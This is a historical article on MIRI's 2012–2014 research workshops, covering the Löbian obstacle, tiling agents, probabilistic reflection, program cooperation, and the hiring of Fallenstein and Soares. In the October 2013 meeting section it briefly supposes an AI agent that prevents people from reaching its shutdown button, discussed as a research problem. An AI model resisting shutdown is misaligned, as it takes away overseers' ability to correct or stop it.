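# How MIRI's research workshops led to the hiring of Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, 2012 to 2014

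## MIRI before 2013 and the trial workshop of November 2012

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and changed its name in early 2013. Its staff at that time described their aim as "Friendly AI", a self-improving AI that reliably keeps goals that are good for people. Researchers now usually call such work AI alignment. In November 2012 MIRI brought four people together for a week of mathematics, as an experiment. MIRI held five more research workshops in 2013, usually a week long, at which staff and invited researchers worked on open mathematical problems. In March 2014 it announced that two participants in these workshops, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, would join its research staff.

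### Twelve years of mostly outreach

For its first four years, MIRI was "just Eliezer Yudkowsky, doing early FAI research", as its executive director Luke Muehlhauser put it in *2013 in Review*. More staff joined from 2004 onwards, and by 2006 they spent most of their effort on outreach. They ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality and AI that became the core of the website Less Wrong.

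Muehlhauser's short list of the research that MIRI published between 2000 and 2012 has a few non-technical works by Yudkowsky, such as "Creating Friendly AI" (2001) and "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), and some philosophical writing on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which deals with choices where other agents can predict what one will do. The only technical items are three papers by Peter de Blanc and Daniel Dewey, which Muehlhauser calls "somewhat technical". He was explaining a change of course that he had helped to make, so he had some reason to understate the earlier work. But he also wrote that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those years than MIRI and its workshops made in 2013, counting Yudkowsky's unpublished work, which outsiders could not check.

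MIRI had tried working in small groups before. In the summer of 2006, de Blanc and Nick Hay joined Yudkowsky to work on AI that pursues goals by weighing consequences. Marcello Herreshoff also worked on this project at times between 2003 and 2009, and he came back for the summer of 2009. In March 2010 MIRI held a decision theory workshop with Yudkowsky, Wei Dai, Stuart Armstrong, Gary Drescher and Anna Salamon, and about a dozen others sat in on parts of it. The workshop led to a mailing list, where, by Muehlhauser's account, much of the later progress on decision theory was made. Most of that progress came from people who did not work for MIRI.

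A research fellow was a full-time, paid researcher on MIRI's staff. A research associate, such as Dewey, was an unpaid outside collaborator with access to MIRI's resources. Fallenstein and Soares were the first researchers MIRI recruited through its workshops, but others had held research posts before them, including de Blanc and Alex Altair, who published a paper comparing decision algorithms in April 2013. Few of these earlier researchers stayed. At the end of 2013, Yudkowsky was the only research fellow among MIRI's five full-time staff, and the other four ran operations.

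In a Less Wrong discussion before the workshop, one reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's years of essay writing had apparently not brought in a single full-time Friendly AI researcher, and asked whether MIRI had expected this. Carl Shulman, then on MIRI's staff, did not dispute the point. He replied that very talented mathematicians and programmers were showing interest, some already in doctoral programmes in AI, but that there was not much of a core team or research programme for them to join. Another commenter wrote that essentially no academics believed MIRI was doing high-quality research. Shulman named a few who had found the work useful, including the philosopher David Chalmers, but conceded that they were a minority and that nobody on the staff had a PhD.

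### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI did have a stock of problems, and the one behind the November 2012 workshop concerns an AI that rewrites itself. Fallenstein later used a toy agent to explain this problem to Muehlhauser in the MIRI interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*.

The agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some fixed formal system T, that the action leads to a good outcome. (T is a set of axioms and rules of inference, for example the usual ones for arithmetic.) Such an agent will never give itself bad goals, because it could not prove that doing so turns out well. It ought, though, to be able to approve a harmless upgrade. Say the upgrade is a faster successor that works on the same rule and acts only on proofs in T. To approve it, the agent needs an argument like this:

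1. If the successor takes an action y, it has found a proof in T that y leads to a good outcome.
2. If T proves that y leads to a good outcome, then y really does lead to a good outcome.
3. So everything the successor does will lead to a good outcome, and building it is safe.

The first step follows from the successor's code. The second is a problem, even though the programmers would not have chosen T if they did not trust its proofs, because the agent must prove this step inside T. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for some sentence φ, then T also proves φ. So if T proved that implication for every sentence, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1.

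The theorem has a short proof, which starts with a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, and from the two together it proves φ. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ". The theorem assumes that T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Together these give "if T proves L, then φ", which is equivalent to L. So T proves L, and therefore φ.

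The agent could avoid the difficulty for any single action y by proving directly that y is good. That defeats the purpose of building a smarter successor, which is to find actions and proofs the original could not. The agent could also reason in a stronger system that does prove T sound, but then its successor has to reason in T, the next successor in something weaker, and so on. MIRI wanted agents that can approve successors with the same goals and equally strong reasoning, generation after generation, and called them tiling agents. The failure of the simple argument above is the Löbian obstacle.

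Fallenstein did not expect a real AI to prove that its actions are good, because any practical system will be uncertain about most things and will have to reason with probabilities. But Löb's theorem, like Tarski's theorem on truth and Turing's result on the halting problem, rests on self-reference, and Fallenstein argued that simple-minded ways of reasoning about one's own probabilities run into similar trouble. On that view, it was worth finding out whether a more sophisticated way would work.

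### Eight days in Berkeley's orbit

Four people worked on this from 11 to 18 November 2012. MIRI listed them as Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, both of Google.

Christiano brought the idea that a probabilistic reasoner might be able to hold consistent beliefs about its own probabilities, and that a fixed-point theorem could show that such a set of beliefs exists. According to Yudkowsky, the group spent the week proving that successive versions either could not work or would not help with self-modifying AI, and found one that held up a day after the workshop should have ended. Yudkowsky had an interest in telling it this way, since he wanted to show mathematicians that Friendly AI leads to real mathematics. The division of credit, at least, matches MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013), a notice of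 a lecture Christiano gave on the subject at Harvard.

The four also spent time on the Löbian obstacle itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had worked on tiling agents for years. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky credited the November workshop with substantially refining that work. MIRI was pleased enough with the week to plan a second workshop for April 2013 before anyone had written up the first.

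### What the four proved

Alfred Tarski showed in 1936 that an expressive formal language cannot contain its own truth predicate. Such a predicate, True, would make True('φ') hold exactly when φ does, where 'φ' is the language's name for the sentence φ. One could then write the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly if it were not. Logicians usually respond either by discussing a language's truth only in a richer language or by allowing some sentences to be neither true nor false. The four called the second response unsatisfying in the draft they released in March 2013 with MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), because the language then cannot express which of its sentences are undefined, and nothing limits how many there are.

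Their alternative, which became the paper "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", puts probability where truth used to be. Let P assign a probability to every sentence of a language, and let it do so coherently: 1 for tautologies, 0 for contradictions, and P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) for any two sentences. Let the language also contain a symbol for P, so that P assigns probabilities to statements about P. The paper's reflection principle is that, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

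> if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

Whenever the probability that the system assigns to φ lies strictly between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. The system's information about its own probabilities is therefore accurate to any finite precision, but not necessarily exact.

Yudkowsky's example shows why that remaining uncertainty is necessary. Let G be the statement "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". If the system gives G a probability of 0.2, then by the reflection principle it is certain that its probability for G is below 0.3. This is the same as being certain of G, so the probability should have been 1. If the system gives G a probability of 0.4, it is certain that the probability is above 0.3 and therefore that G is false, so the probability should have been 0. Any other probability below or above 0.3 leads to the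 same kind of contradiction.

That leaves exactly 0.3, which produces no contradiction. The system is certain that its probability for G lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and within every narrower interval around 0.3, but it is uncertain whether that probability is below 0.3. It gives 30% to "just under 0.3", which would make G true, and 70% to "exactly 0.3 or just over", which would make G false.

The principle avoids the paradox only because its inequalities are strict. If they were replaced with ≤, one could set both a and b to 0.3, and the system would be certain that its probability for G is exactly 0.3. It would then conclude that G is false, and the paradox would return. This is an easy mistake to make. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a post meant to help newcomers through the paper, stated the principle with ≤ in its premise until a commenter pointed out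 the error.

The proof that such a P exists uses Christiano's fixed-point idea. It assigns to each candidate P the set of all coherent probability assignments that describe P correctly in the sense of the principle. A generalisation of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one P belongs to its own set, and so describes itself correctly.

### What the result left undone

The argument shows that a suitable P exists but gives no way to compute it, so an AI could not run it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a later paper by MIRI researchers, presents a computable algorithm, which an AI could run at least in principle. The algorithm assigns probabilities to all the statements of a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and refines them over time.

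The result also did not remove the Löbian obstacle. MIRI wrote in its announcement that a similar approach might get around Löb's theorem, "but this has not yet been explored". If the system supposes that its probability for G, the 30% statement, is under 0.3, it must be certain of G, because that supposition is what G asserts. A reasoner that trusted its own probabilities would give G less than 0.3 on the same supposition. A system can therefore know its probabilities without trusting them, and an agent needs that trust when deciding whether to build a successor. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he did not show that such agents tile. The paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

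MIRI also announced a second result, a probabilistic set theory with unrestricted comprehension, the rule that every property defines a set. In ordinary logic, this rule leads to Russell's paradox. The mathematics was not yet settled, and when Yudkowsky presented the draft paper, he said the set theory was at an even earlier stage and could easily not work out.

### Praise, and a charge of overselling

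John Baez, a mathematical physicist with a widely read blog, and Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, took an interest in the draft, though neither had a stake in MIRI. Their attention mattered a lot to an organisation with hardly any academic standing. It is evidence that the mathematics was interesting, but it doesn't show whether the mathematics helps anyone build a safe AI.

The second question came up in late 2013, after Muehlhauser discussed the result in *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*. He asked why nobody had described "reflectively consistent probabilistic metamathematics" until 2013, even though the ideas behind it went back at least to the 1940s. He answered that theoretical researchers leave a good deal of easy progress unmade, and that MIRI's work had found plenty of it. A commenter objected that MIRI kept bringing up this one result and had "oversold" it.

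The commenter was Jacob Steinhardt, whom Fallenstein addressed by name in the replies. He was listed as a participant in the April 2013 workshop, and MIRI (2014) described him as a Stanford graduate student in computer science and named him among the guests at a strategy meeting that October.

Steinhardt thought the result interesting but questioned its use for AI. People predict their own future behaviour well enough without solving Löb's theorem, he wrote, and he had seen no argument that AIs should be different. Computer scientists also routinely prove facts about programs, even though the general problem is undecidable. An AI could restrict itself to modifications that are easy to check, or demand a safety proof with each one.

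Christiano, whose idea it was, agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the significance of the result. But he thought Steinhardt had missed that no formal framework yet captured reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". People manage such reasoning, which Christiano took as a reason to expect that a framework exists and to look for it.

Fallenstein was less conciliatory and called the program-analysis example "pretty terrible". Fallenstein argued that MIRI's work starts by requiring a proof for every modification, and that the obstacle appears one step later, when the modified agent will itself act on proofs that nobody has seen yet. This seems right and answers the example, but not the point about human beings, which Fallenstein answered with numbers. An AI might rewrite itself billions of times, and a risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite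 would be enough for it to keep its goals with 99% probability. Fallenstein accepted that the martingale, a statistical tool Steinhardt had suggested, helps by allowing somewhat larger risks at some steps. But most steps would still need extreme confidence about situations that no experiment can reproduce in advance, and formal proof was the only method Fallenstein knew of that provides it. Fallenstein expected that a human being who tried to make billions of changes to their own mind would either end up with different values or resort to formal proofs too.

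The disagreement was about whether a self-improving AI would need that much certainty at each step, and neither side had evidence on it. There was less to argue about on the charge of overselling. Christiano described his own work in this area as "plausibly but not obviously a significant contribution", which is much more modest than MIRI's claims on his behalf.

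## The five workshops of 2013 and how they were used to find researchers

MIRI (2013) published its strategy for the year in April 2013, while the second workshop was still under way. Its staff had decided to put less effort into outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI, after dozens of hours of planning since January and advice from more than 20 outsiders.

MIRI doubted that more outreach would achieve much. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge were also taking it up, and had more prestige. MIRI had already passed the Singularity Summit to Singularity University and its rationality training to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. It preferred mathematics to other kinds of research partly because people were easier to hire for it. Few people knew enough to do good work on AI strategy,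 or on philosophical questions such as how to extrapolate human values. But a mathematician could quickly understand a clearly stated problem, and might enjoy working on it without sharing MIRI's worries. MIRI cited Gowers, who had commented on the draft from the November 2012 workshop within hours of its release.

The post did not commit MIRI to hiring: "We may hire new mathematical researchers, but we might not." MIRI was somewhat short of money and wanted to learn how to produce this kind of research before committing to salaries. Small workshops cost about $5,000 each, which made them a cheap way to try out different people and formats. In July, Muehlhauser (2013) still expected that recruiting enough mathematical talent for a research team would take several years.

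In MIRI's review of 2013, Muehlhauser wrote that the workshops and the accompanying descriptions of open problems were meant to find people MIRI should hire full-time, show the problems to more researchers, and make progress on them. He put hiring first, but by then he expected to hire two of the participants. The April post had presented the workshops mainly as a way to produce mathematics and learn how to produce it.

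### From April to December

MIRI's *Research Workshops*, a page that lists all its workshops, gives the dates and themes for 2013, and Muehlhauser's review gives the numbers.

| Dates | Place | Participants | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–24 April | Berkeley | 12 | Several open problems at once |
| 8–14 July | Berkeley | 8 | Löbian obstacle, logical omniscience |
| 7–13 September | Berkeley | 11 | Decision theory |
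| 23–29 November | Oxford | 11 | Self-reflective agents, logical omniscience |
| 14–20 December | Berkeley | 13 | Löbian obstacle, probabilistic logic |

In April MIRI tried as many problems with as many people as it could, to learn quickly which problems it could make progress on and which researchers were likely to contribute. In its March announcement, MIRI listed the four participants of November 2012 and eight others: Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey from Oxford, Fallenstein from the University of Vienna, Patrick LaVictoire from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Steinhardt and Jacob Taylor from Stanford, and Andrew Critch and Qiaochu Yuan from Berkeley. MIRI planned for the eight to leave after nine days. In the end five people stayed for the full three weeks. The group improved the reflection principle from the November workshop and made progress on Fallenstein's approach to the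 Löbian obstacle and on cooperation between programs.

Muehlhauser judged that the July workshop produced less per day than April's. Its main result concerns logical omniscience, the assumption in ordinary probability theory that every provable statement has probability 1, however hard the proof is to find. A real reasoner has to be uncertain about mathematics, and it might learn as scientists do, by growing more confident in a general claim as it finds more cases that fit. This suits Π1 statements, which a single counterexample would refute, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". The July group proved that a system that learns in this way, and so becomes certain of every true Π1 statement, can end up giving probability zero to true statements of a more complex form, "for every number n there is a number m such that …". (The statement that there are infinitely many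 primes has this form.) Abram Demski, one of the participants, described the result in a blog post, but MIRI (2014) did not release the report by Will Sawin and Demski until December 2014.

The September workshop included Wei Dai and Gary Drescher, who had attended the 2010 decision theory workshop, and Vladimir Slepnev, who had been on that workshop's mailing list. The participants collected well-posed problems, invented new puzzles, and formalised parts of updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation.

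The Future of Humanity Institute hosted the November workshop, MIRI's first outside Berkeley. By December, the slow writing-up of results had become a nuisance. Fallenstein explained in *Results from MIRI's December workshop* that the participants had tried a new approach, writing up their results during the week and in the days right after it, while they were still fresh. This produced the seven short reports listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), four of them by Fallenstein or Soares. Several of the results built on the July and November workshops and on work that Christiano, Fallenstein and others had done in between.

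### Two programs that look for a proof

The most finished product of the April workshop was the paper *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The paper considers players that are computer programs, each of which can read the other's source code before choosing.

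Game theorists had known since the 1980s that a program can then safely cooperate with exact copies of itself. The paper calls this program CliqueBot. But two CliqueBots written in slightly different ways will defect against each other. FairBot is more flexible. It searches for a proof, in the usual axioms of arithmetic (Peano arithmetic), that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

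When two FairBots meet, each is waiting for proof about the other, and it looks as if they could just as well both defect as both cooperate. In fact they always cooperate:

1. If arithmetic proves that the first program cooperates, the second finds the proof and cooperates too. The same holds the other way round.
2. Suppose, then, that arithmetic proves "both cooperate". Each program finds the proof it needs, so both do cooperate.
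3. Arithmetic can itself carry out this reasoning from the two source codes. It therefore proves "if arithmetic proves that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic then proves that both cooperate. Each program finds a proof and cooperates.

Löb's theorem, which stops an agent from trusting its successor's proofs, makes cooperation possible here. No matching argument leads to mutual defection, because FairBot defects only when its search for a proof fails. A proof in arithmetic that the search will fail would also prove arithmetic consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. A real program could check only proofs up to some length, but a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs still gives mutual cooperation if the limit is high enough.

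FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could gain by defecting. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the post that announced the paper, LaVictoire explained that this matters because anything in nature that doesn't predict your actions can count as a CooperateBot, and an agent shouldn't make concessions to rocks for not falling on it. The group's solution, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It looks for this proof in a slightly stronger system, arithmetic plus the assumption that arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against CooperateBot, and cannot be exploited either. According to LaVictoire, the group found nothing better than one of his older designs until Bárász and Herreshoff had written software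 that works out how any two such programs will play.

PrudentBot is still not the best program against every opponent. A program the group called TrollBot cooperates with an opponent only if it can prove that the opponent would cooperate with a program that always defects. TrollBot therefore cooperates with CooperateBot but not with PrudentBot. The group found no satisfactory definition of "best" that any program of this kind meets.

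The April workshop also built on earlier work. FairBot first appeared in a 2010 post on Less Wrong, and the paper credits Slepnev with the proof that two FairBots cooperate. LaVictoire called the result "a far cry from a practical approach", but later papers have used it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extended it to programs with limited resources, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses FairBot to show how programs that read each other's code can reach a cooperative equilibrium. The project also brought MIRI closer to LaVictoire, whom its July newsletter described as a research associate.

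### 227 applications

Thirty-five different researchers filled the 55 places at the five workshops. Fourteen came more than once, and only Yudkowsky came to all five. Another seven people visited for the first day only, including the mathematician Nik Weaver, who gave a tutorial in December on his paper responding to MIRI's work on tiling agents.

From June, people could apply through MIRI's website. According to MIRI's review, it had received 227 serious applications by the end of the year and had not yet processed 47 of them. It judged 60 applicants promising, about a third of those it had processed, and 23 of the 60 attended a workshop in 2013. About half of these 23 had previously had little or no contact with MIRI. The participant lists also contain 23 people who first attended after April, so every newcomer may have applied through the form, including those MIRI had approached itself.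 Even so, about a dozen new people in half a year was a lot for an organisation with one research fellow.

Fifteen of the 35 had a PhD, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science. Three held a university post at the level of assistant professor or above, and three were women. First-time participants rated how happy they were to have come on a scale from 0 to 10, and the median answer was 8.5.

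Muehlhauser was less satisfied. Almost all the participants were under 30 and had published little, and he wanted more experienced people, who would know related results and how to get a paper through peer review. The workshops had also led to less independent work on Friendly AI than he had hoped. In a conversation with Steinhardt that MIRI (2014) summarised, he suggested that this was because researchers who treated the problems as logic puzzles could work all day on something very close to what MIRI cared about and still produce nothing useful to it. Those who had contributed most by far kept asking how an AI would use the answer. If he was right, mathematical ability alone was a poor guide to whom MIRI should hire, although in its April 2013 strategy MIRI had counted it as an advantage that mathematicians did not need to share its concerns.

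### Yudkowsky's part in the workshops

Yudkowsky supplied most of the problems. He brought a draft of the tiling agents paper to the April workshop, rewrote much of it based on what happened there, and published it in June. In October he gave a talk at MIT on tiling agents and robust cooperation. Each workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials on its problems so that newcomers could start working on them.

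The tiling agents paper had taken about two months of researchers' time, so MIRI looked for a less time-consuming way to describe problems. Yudkowsky wrote his thoughts on a problem in a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger and others turned them into clearer posts for Less Wrong. The first post, published in December 2013, was about naturalised induction, the question of how a reasoner can learn about a world while treating itself as a physical part of it.

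Muehlhauser defended the ratio of four operations staff to one research fellow because it kept administrative work away from research. The ratio also meant that Yudkowsky's judgement counted for a great deal. In a footnote to MIRI's review, Muehlhauser wrote that "Friendly AI research" would, for most of the post, mean what Yudkowsky thinks of as such research. This weakens Muehlhauser's observation about who contributed most, because people who approached the problems as Yudkowsky did were bound to do well on a measure that came from him.

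### The October meeting

Steinhardt and two other outsiders pressed MIRI on these points on 27 October 2013. The others were Holden Karnofsky, co-CEO of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is the edited and partly paraphrased transcript of the conversation. Karnofsky began by saying that he and the other two often talked about how bad MIRI's strategy seemed. One of his main questions was whether MIRI was engaging the people it most needed to engage.

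Muehlhauser argued that technical problems attracted highly intelligent people more easily than strategy research did, and that academics were more willing to consider them. He also wanted these people to think about strategy, and was getting some workshop participants into a reading group on Nick Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*. Steinhardt thought this was oversimplified. He said that people have different skills, and that he was not sure mathematicians had the best ones for the job.

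After lunch Karnofsky described two ways to get more people. MIRI could interest mathematicians in its problems, or it could go after academics in Steinhardt's field. He favoured the second, because he thought Friendly AI was far too hard for a team that Yudkowsky trained himself and wanted it to become an academic field like string theory. Yudkowsky would have liked that idea more if he could have pictured it working, but he could not see how everyone would learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody learning, years earlier, to build one that was not friendly. The dispute puzzled Muehlhauser, since engaging academics was a large part of his daily work. He suspected they disagreed only about which academics to engage.

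MIRI's choice of problems strongly affected which researchers it found. Yudkowsky told the meeting that he did not consider the Löbian obstacle a big obstacle to AI, and that a future theory might avoid it. He valued it because it was "crisp enough" for other people to work on. Steinhardt had attended a workshop and had heard Yudkowsky say this before, but he had taken him to mean that it was a small obstacle that AI researchers would have to overcome. Yudkowsky's explanation supports much of Steinhardt's point about skills, because an organisation that picks problems for their mathematical crispness will mostly find mathematicians, whether or not they are the people it needs.

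Amodei thought MIRI could do without such crispness, because academics would formalise a problem themselves if MIRI explained in plain English what it was and why it mattered. Yudkowsky replied that in his experience he had to do 50 to 80 per cent of the work before anyone else could take a problem up. As a test case, he proposed designing an agent that modifies itself but keeps its shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested a program that regularly reads an input and halts if the input is 1. Yudkowsky objected that this left out the difficulty. An agent that wants to stack red blocks as high as possible has a reason to stop anyone from reaching the button, and the task was to remove that reason. After several more attempts to state the problem, Steinhardt said he understood it but thought other problems had to come first. Steinhardt was an able computer scientist with the problem's author in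 the room, so the exchange supports Yudkowsky's view that problems were hard to hand over. It has little bearing on whether MIRI should have been handing over problems in logic.

They also disagreed about how to recognise a good recruit. Yudkowsky complained that people invented schemes for Friendly AI without attacking those schemes the way a computer security expert would. Karnofsky expected this to change once able people took the subject seriously. Yudkowsky was sceptical, but he named Fallenstein, who had been putting a lot of time into the problems for many weeks, as one person who might be acquiring the skill. Steinhardt objected that Yudkowsky seemed to judge people by whether they agreed with what he found obvious. Steinhardt said that for at least the first 100 hours, MIRI should look at people's general skills and ignore whether their proposals were reasonable. Someone who attended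 only one week-long workshop would hardly have reached 100 hours by the end.

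## How Fallenstein and Soares came to be hired

Benja Fallenstein was working on the problems MIRI studied before she had any connection to its workshops. She had a mathematics degree from the University of Vienna and a research job at Bristol University, where she built mathematical models of human and animal behaviour. In her spare time she studied decision algorithms, AI forecasting and reasoning systems that refer to themselves, and she posted some of this work on Less Wrong.

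One of Fallenstein's posts described the Löbian obstacle and proposed a way around it. When a commenter asked for a problem that her approach could solve but a program that refers to its own source code could not, she replied that she didn't have an answer yet. Yudkowsky still recommended the post in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, where he presented the draft from the November 2012 workshop.

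MIRI invited Fallenstein to the April 2013 workshop, two months before its application form went online. By August she had attended two workshops and planned to attend one more, in December. She ended up attending four of that year's five, and only Yudkowsky attended more.

In the August interview in which she explained the Löbian obstacle, Fallenstein also told MIRI why she was willing to work on it. She thought the research was risky, and that anyone who wanted to be sure of avoiding a dead end should pick a topic closer to what people already understood. But she feared that if researchers waited until they knew how general AI would work, they would not have enough time to make it safe. She did not expect the current results to apply directly to a future AI, but she hoped for "insights that lead to insights".

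Fallenstein also disagreed with Muehlhauser, her future employer, about how much of an AI would need a logical structure. He suggested that only a small part might need one, as with the safety-critical parts of flight-control software. She expected the AI to prove theorems about all of its own components, which surprised him because formal verification takes a great deal of computation and human labour. She answered with her own conjecture that one could design an AI from scratch so that its mathematical intuitions were easy to turn into formal proofs.

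### An unspecified amount of trust

The simplest way around the Löbian obstacle is for each successor to use a weaker theory than its predecessor. Let T0 be the usual axioms of set theory, let T1 add the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 add the same assumption about T1, and so on. In an example from *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), an agent starts with T7 and can justify only seven rewrites in this way before its successors reach T0.

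Fallenstein's approach, parametric polymorphism, leaves the number unspecified. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed it in their tiling agents paper. In outline, one takes the usual axioms of arithmetic and adds a symbol κ (kappa), which stands for some natural number. No axiom fixes which number it is. The resulting system, T, also has a rule about its own proofs:

> If T proves φ, and κ is greater than 0, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

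Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove in T that nothing bad will happen in the next κ steps, and it is considering building a successor that uses the same T and the same criterion. The agent knows from the successor's code that the successor will act only if it can prove in T that nothing bad will happen in the κ steps that follow. The rule lets the agent conclude that nothing bad will happen in the first κ − 1 of those steps. Building the successor takes one step, which the agent can check directly, and this brings the total to κ. (If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.) The agent therefore has the proof it needs. Its successor can approve another successor in the same way, so no generation has to use a weaker system.

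Löb's theorem is not a problem here because T lacks the full principle "if T proves φ, then φ" and has only the version with κ − 1. One can also check from outside T that it is trustworthy. If κ is 0, the rule is vacuously true, so everything T proves is true for κ = 0. If κ is 1, the rule means only that T's theorems are true for κ = 0, which was just checked. The same argument then works for 2, 3 and every later number.

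A human observer can therefore conclude that the agents are safe for any number of steps. The agents themselves can't, because if they could carry out this argument in T, then T would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. They can't even prove that κ is greater than 0. If T proved that, the rule would give T complete trust in every theorem that does not mention κ, and by Löb's theorem T would then prove 0 = 1. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a later variant, differs from Fallenstein's original on this point because it lets an agent prove that κ is greater than any given number, as its inventor noted in the discussion.

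Goals without a time limit are also a problem. Suppose the goal is for someone to press a button eventually, and the successor acts only on a proof in T that this will happen. The agent that builds the successor can conclude only that, if κ is greater than 0, the button will be pressed. If that agent accepts this weaker kind of proof, its own builder can conclude only that the button will be pressed if κ is greater than 1, so the countdown returns. Fallenstein kept looking for faults in her idea, and one of her reports from the December workshop dealt with the loss of mathematical strength in one formalization of it.

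### Five hundred hours

Nate Soares came to these problems later and had much more to learn. In *On saving the world*, he wrote that he decided at fourteen to save the world, which he then took to mean redesigning its governments. He chose not to pursue mathematics because he thought charisma and political connections would matter more. He studied economics and computer science in Washington, D.C., tried three start-ups, and became a software engineer at Google. After work he wrote a book about reforming government and built a website to teach people to think more clearly.

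While researching the website, he kept finding articles on Less Wrong that said what he was trying to say, only better. They were part of Yudkowsky's Sequences. He eventually read the rest, and they convinced him that he had spent nearly a decade on the wrong problem. He was wary of being won over by a single writer, so he spent many months rethinking the question from the start. By July 2013 he agreed with MIRI's conclusions.

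Soares wrote this account partly because people had asked where his passion came from, but mostly because he felt he had to tell the story before moving on. He admitted that it left a lot out, including constant doubt and a year in which he burned out and gave up on the idea. Still, it partly answers the Less Wrong reader who had asked before the November 2012 workshop why years of essays had not produced a single full-time researcher. The essays had now helped Soares become one, though it also took a good deal of effort on his part.

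In August 2013 Soares began donating to MIRI and studying mathematics alongside his job. By his own figures, he spent just under 500 hours over about eighteen weeks on seven textbooks and finished five. He took most of the seven from a page of recommended courses for mathematical researchers that MIRI had put online in March. He feared that he had started too late and could do no more than earn money and give it away, but he found textbooks "joyfully easy" compared with trying to convince the world of his political ideas.

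In its review of 2013, MIRI said Soares was the only person it knew of who had been able to attend a workshop because of the courses page. About a dozen people had contacted MIRI about the page by the end of the year. MIRI suspected that many more were using it, because it had received more visits than the donations page. But visits are weak evidence of study, since few visitors can have spent 500 hours on the textbooks listed there.

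Soares also wrote explanations of what he was learning. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an index of posts on the subject, dates his walkthrough of the tiling agents paper to 13 December 2013, the day before the December workshop began. He summarised the paper in less technical language and collected typos and suggestions for its authors. This was useful to MIRI, which was short of people who could explain its problems and hoped to hire some in 2014.

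### The December workshop

MIRI invited Soares for the first two days of the workshop and told him he could stay longer if it went well. It did, and he helped Fallenstein find a result, which Soares then wrote up as "Fallenstein's Monster".

The monster is a makeshift formal system designed to avoid the procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky wrote about in another of the week's reports. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so it can wait. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button.

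The argument works for any agent that trusts its own future reasoning enough. An agent that uses ordinary set theory presses the button, because it can't assume that what its later self proves is true and so can't make the argument. Fallenstein and Soares concluded that the Löbian obstacle is how set theory avoids the paradox, and that any good solution to the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back.

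Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already described an endless series of theories for agents to use, in which each theory proves that everything the next one proves is true. These theories are consistent, but they prove some false statements. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein (2013) reported a different series that she had worked out with Christiano, in which the theories prove only truths. They achieved this with a weaker requirement, that each theory prove only that the next one is consistent.

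The theory Tn consists of the usual axioms of arithmetic plus the axiom that if n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then Tn+1 is consistent. Arithmetic can check this condition mechanically for any particular n, so if set theory is in fact consistent, Tn proves that Tn+1 is consistent. But arithmetic can't prove that the condition holds for every n, because that would prove set theory consistent. If arithmetic could prove in general that each theory proves the next one consistent, the whole series would be inconsistent, by an argument like Löb's.

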